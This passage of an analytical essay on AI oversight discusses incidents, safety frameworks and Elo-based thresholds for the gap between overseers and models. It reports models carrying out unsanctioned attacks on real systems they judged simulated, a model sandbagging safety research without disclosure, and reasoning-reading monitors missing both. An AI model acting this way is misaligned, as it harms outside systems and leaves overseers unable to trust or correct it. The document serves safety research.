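- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
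- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the episode, it usually carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real, and stopped in reruns only when the evidence was unmistakable.

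When it wasn't pursuing a flag, Mythos 5 could recognize the signs that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to judge it real. The company concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and it has withdrawn its earlier suggestion that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

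Mythos 5 showed a similar pattern in AISI's tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the project's developers as part of the test. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

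The proposed "flexible adversarial strategy under uncertainty" includes the skill of judging whether a situation is a test. These incidents suggest that models can have much of that skill and still fail to use it during a task. A short quiz about whether a system is real could therefore overestimate how well a model would judge its surroundings during a long attack.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the records, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Reading a model's reasoning helps an overseer less if the overseer accepts the model's mistakes. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so these monitors would have failed without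 the model trying to mislead them.

Newer Anthropic models do better, but this improvement alone doesn't make such tests safe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real systems. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

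AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access during a test, and is adding monitors that can block actions as they happen. It also checks that each task can be solved as intended, because a faulty prompt in some runs had led the agent to infer that the only solution lay outside the exercise. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and now monitors everything the model does internally. Defended ranges will need these precautions even more, because a good defender closes the intended routes, which gives the attacker a reason to look for others.

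## Setting a threshold from the scores

A developer can use scores from games and defended networks to guide oversight only if it decides in advance which score would change how it oversees a model, and what the change would be. AI companies already do this for some dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. At least one has also defined levels of the ability to get around oversight.

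### Levels already in writing

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reached Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness meant working out and using relevant facts about its own deployment, and stealth meant getting around basic oversight. Google DeepMind planned to respond with an automated monitor that would read the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reached Level 2 if the same risk remained even with a monitor reading its outputs. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for Level 2 and was still researching one.

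Level 2 was in effect an oversight threshold, because it marked the point where one particular technique would no longer be enough. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, kept both definitions but called the whole section "illustrative only". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had added protocols for misaligned models to its levels for a different ability, that of accelerating AI research.

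Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) strengthened Level 1 and renamed it the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" Tracked Capability Level. Tracked Capability Levels are a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches this one when, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk of an internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards. It can also accept the risk because it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to cause harm.

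Version 3.1 has no equivalent of Level 2. The levels above the tracked one depend on how far a model accelerates or automates AI research, so the framework no longer marks the point where reading a model's reasoning stops working. Research ability may be a poor substitute for that marker, since Claude Opus 4.8 improved at coding while getting worse at handling adversaries. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may reach a level before the next assessment, but only for the higher levels.

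Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests for the original two levels. The tests used simulated computer tasks to measure whether a model could understand its own setup and get around simple checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and the company concluded that the model had reached neither level. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separately assesses the new tracked level.

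*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. But it calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the level. The definition also doesn't specify how good "basic" oversight is or how often it may fail, and nobody can turn the level into a planning gap without knowing both.

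Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's early policies matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, instead emphasizes published Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic judged the risk from its models by considering their capabilities and its safeguards together. It has also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Google DeepMind's level therefore seems to be a reasoned judgment about particular models.

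The items closest to adversarial planning in OpenAI's framework, as *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) summarized it, were three lower-priority areas: deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy. Deliberate underperformance involves one part of adversarial planning, because the model hides its ability. Long-range autonomy is closer to the database migration, which requires a long plan but has no opponent.

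### Trusting a model because of what it cannot do

It is hard to test what a model wants, but easier to test what it can do. If every route to a catastrophe requires an ability that the model lacks, a developer can trust the model not to cause one, whatever its motives. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, present this as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It has five steps:

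1. Measures such as code review and security monitoring have stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for.
2. A model under oversight at least as strong, and similar to people in the ways that matter, would therefore need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. The researchers set this at the 95th percentile.
3. The model would also need basic situational awareness, because it can't choose a workable plan without understanding its situation.
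4. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of the two.
5. The model therefore couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The argument requires no assumption about the model's motives. It also doesn't depend on anyone reading the model's reasoning, so a monitor that reads it adds protection.

Under the proposed rule, the argument holds as long as the model passes fewer than nine of the 11 awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests. A model that passed every awareness test would still count as incapable if it passed only three stealth tests. As models improve at most things, an argument like this comes to depend on whichever necessary ability improves most slowly.

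The argument then becomes much weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires four abilities and a developer is 80% confident, for each one, that the model lacks it. If the four judgments were independent, the chance that the model had all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If tests then showed that the model had three of them, the chance would rise to 20%.

Adversarial planning may lag behind other abilities. Models have improved quickly at long software tasks and at attacking undefended networks, but more capable models showed little sign of deceiving better in the Werewolf and Among Us tests. This evidence is weak because both tests relied on prompting, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect choices in small betting games are evidence against such a lag.

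The comparison with employees is also weaker than it looks. Most people never try to sabotage their employer, so the record doesn't show how many determined saboteurs the same measures would stop. Oversight of employees relies on the threat of prison and lost careers, which may not deter a model. And one model can run as many copies, whereas human saboteurs have to recruit each other.

A model might also cause harm without outplanning anyone. Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems after misjudging their situation, and a test of stealth would not have predicted those incidents.

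Phuong and colleagues apply their result to the tested model and its immediate successors. Including the successors is risky if an ability can return within one release, as resistance to manipulation seems to have done in Claude Opus 5. The argument needs new tests for each release and any version that a developer has trained further.

A trusted model that understands little about adversaries will probably also be a poor monitor, so a developer would want a model that rates high as an overseer and low as an adversary. In the AmongUs-X results, larger models were better at detection but not at deception, which gives some hope that such models exist.

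### A worked threshold

A threshold based on the planning gap would use the actual overseers' lead over the actual model. All the numbers in this example are invented. A company requires its overseers to win at least 90% of contests against the model. Under the Elo formula, this takes a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1) ≈ 382 points.

Tests put the overseers' lead at 600 points, with an uncertainty of 120. To be careful, the company uses the lower end of that range. Its margin is

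600 − 120 − 382 = 98 points.

If the model improves faster than its overseers, shrinking their 98-point margin by 50 points a month, the margin will last about two months.

The answer depends heavily on the success rate that the company requires:

| Required success per contest | Lead needed | Margin | Time until the margin runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 239 | 4.8 months |
| 90% | 382 | 98 | 2.0 months |
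| 95% | 512 | −32 | Already gone |
| 99% | 798 | −318 | Already gone |

To choose the required win rate, the company has to estimate how much harm one failure could do and how many contests there will be. If the model can make ten independent attempts and needs only one success, overseers who win 90% of contests will stop all ten only 35% of the time. To stop all ten 90% of the time, they would have to win about 99% of contests, which takes a lead of roughly 790 points.

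To measure the lead, the real overseers play against the model on tasks like the ones it will do, with their usual tools and time limits. If the overseers had a 600-point lead, they would win about 97% of contests. Measuring that lead to within 120 points at 95% confidence would take around 270 independent contests. The model would win only about eight of them, so the estimate would depend on those few losses by the overseers.

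Few companies could spare their engineers for 270 realistic exercises. They could instead rate both sides against intermediate opponents, or have a model stand in for the engineers. Both shortcuts add error, and a rating can hide a particular attack that usually works.

The uncertainty of 120 points accounts for luck but not for the chance that the test measures the wrong skill. That error may be larger, since results in one game often don't carry over to another. To estimate it, the company could measure the lead on several quite different tasks. If the results ranged from 300 to 900 points, an uncertainty of 120 would be far too small.

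To estimate the monthly loss, the company has to run the same test on several releases and on its overseers at the same times. It needs both sides' rates of improvement because if the model gains 80 points a month and the overseers gain 30, the margin shrinks by only 50. With three or four releases, the estimate would be very rough. If the margin shrank by 100 points a month, it would last one month instead of two.

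Models also usually improve in steps, when the developer releases a new version. If new releases come every three months and each reduces the lead by 150 points, the margin of 98 points is enough for the current model but not for the next one. The company should prepare stronger oversight before the next release instead of waiting for the margin to shrink.

An alert threshold like the one Google DeepMind uses for its higher levels would help here. If the company tests every three months, the lower end of its estimate must be at least 382 + (3 × 50) = 532 points for the lead to last until the next test. The lower end is only 480, so the alert should already be on. The company could strengthen its oversight now or test monthly, which would lower the threshold to 432.

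### Why a score may be too low

A measured rating is the best that testers managed to get from a model, so the true rating may be higher. Phuong and colleagues adjusted their prompts to get the best performance from Google's Gemini models, then reused those prompts on other developers' models. They have less confidence in those results.

Better elicitation could easily use up the margin in the worked example. The training that nearly tripled one team's win rate in Secret Mafia raised the odds of winning by as much as a gain of about 240 Elo points would, which is more than twice the margin.

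Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kind of software, tools and computing power that people will probably give them. In its framework, the company warns that outsiders may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than it does in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does. Planning against overseers fits neither case well, because few users have a reason to bring out that ability, but a hostile model would have one.

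Most game tests also test a single model without tools, while a deployed model may be able to write programs, keep notes and work in a team. A team could have one agent study the overseers while others do the assigned work. If tools and teamwork added 100 points to the model's rating and nothing to the overseers', the margin would be gone. Testers should give the model all the tools it will have when deployed, and test the whole team if a team will do the work.

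A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers have begun to check for this. For example, the Google DeepMind report on Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Tests of adversarial planning are especially easy to recognize, because few ordinary tasks require a model to outwit someone checking its work.

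Deliberate underperformance is the hardest of these problems because extra effort by the testers may not help. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a case OpenAI reported in November 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

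In terms of odds, the drop from 16% to 10% equals about 94 Elo points, nearly the whole margin in the example. This conversion gives only a sense of scale, since completing a coding task isn't the same as winning a contest. The low scores were also associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so they don't show that it was hiding its ability to protect itself. But a test of adversarial planning is itself safety work, and a model with similar doubts might hold back on it too.

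Testers could look for this by presenting the same game in different ways, for example as a safety test, a puzzle and a commercial product. A large difference in scores would show that at least one was too low. They could also train the model to win, since a model that reliably earns rewards for good moves has less room to hold back. Neither check is conclusive, because a model that held back equally in every version would show no difference, and one that recognized the training might resist it. A model that can lower its score without anyone noticing also has some of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

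### Why a score may be too high

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In many of them, testers tell the model that it has an opponent and what it has to achieve. Phuong and colleagues, for instance, gave clear instructions to act stealthily or break rules. In real use, a hostile model would first have to notice an opportunity and decide it was worth the risk. Testers may also allow many attempts with no penalty for failure. Weak or absent opponents, other players' invalid moves and leaked solutions also inflate scores.

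Human baselines need the same care. Two of the stealth tests had only five human participants each, and in one of them people scored surprisingly low. Phuong and colleagues suspect that these participants put less effort into the long task than the models did. Because the groups were small, the researchers compared models with the better half of the participants instead of the top 5%. The low scores and this comparison both make it easier for a model to count as highly skilled. The researchers call their exact pass marks "somewhat arbitrary".

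In another test, models did better than people partly because they replied faster. When the researchers slowed one model's replies, its success rate fell by eight percentage points. A deployed model would probably have the same advantage, but speed isn't planning. A developer who mistook it for planning might tighten the wrong safeguard, when simply delaying the model's replies would have removed part of the advantage.

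Overrating the model as an adversary leads to unnecessary restrictions, which cost money and prevent useful work. Overrating the overseers is more dangerous, because it makes their lead over the model look larger than it is. This can happen if they know an exercise is coming and pay more attention than usual, or if the test involves a type of attack they have practiced against. A company could reduce this error by adding surprise exercises to the overseers' normal work.

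### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set level of ability, such as the stealth of a top human. A relative threshold is a set planning gap, so it moves when the overseers improve, for example with help from AI.

Fixed and relative thresholds can give very different warnings. In the worked example, suppose the model gains 80 points a month and the overseers gain 30. The model would reach a fixed threshold 100 points above its current rating in about five weeks, and the relative threshold in about two months. If new AI tools let the overseers gain 80 points a month as well, the model would never reach the relative threshold but would still reach the fixed one in about five weeks. If the overseers stopped improving, the model would reach both at about the same time.

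A fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to check and harder for a developer to move when it becomes inconvenient. It needs opponents that stay the same, such as an unchanging program or people of known skill, because Elo ratings are meaningful only relative to each other. But a fixed threshold doesn't take the current overseers into account, so a model could score well below a level set years ago and still outplan an understaffed review team.

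Fixed thresholds therefore suit decisions about a model's status. When a model crosses one, the developer could stop treating it as trusted, stop using it as the only monitor of another model, and start measuring the planning gap regularly. The developer would also no longer be able to argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, and would have to rely on evidence about its safeguards or motives.

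A relative threshold suits decisions about how much oversight a particular use needs. As the lead shrinks, the company in the database migration could give reviewers more time per script. If extra time helps as much as it did in odds chess, this might restore much of the lead. The company could also audit more scripts at random or withdraw some of the model's permissions. If the lead still fell below 382 points, the company would stop using the model for that work until better oversight restored the lead.

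Any AI that helps the overseers needs its own testing, because it may share the model's blind spots. If the helper is the untrusted model itself, it can withhold help when it matters. The company should measure the lead again without any assistance it can't trust, and use the lower figure.

Google DeepMind's current framework combines the two types. Reaching the tracked level is a fixed trigger for an assessment, in which the company weighs the model's capabilities and inclinations against the company's defenses. But the company can also judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of similar models from other developers, which would permit weak security if everyone's security were weak.

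Weighing all the evidence together, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do, suits a risk that depends on both the model and its overseers, but it gives outsiders no single number to hold the developer to. A developer under pressure to release a model could raise its estimate of the overseers' ability instead of restricting the model. This would be harder if the developer published the test and the required success rate before it had the results, and let someone else check them. Anthropic's policy has rules for choosing external reviewers and for the access they get. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's framework allows for outside experts "as needed" but doesn't say when it would involve them or what they would see.
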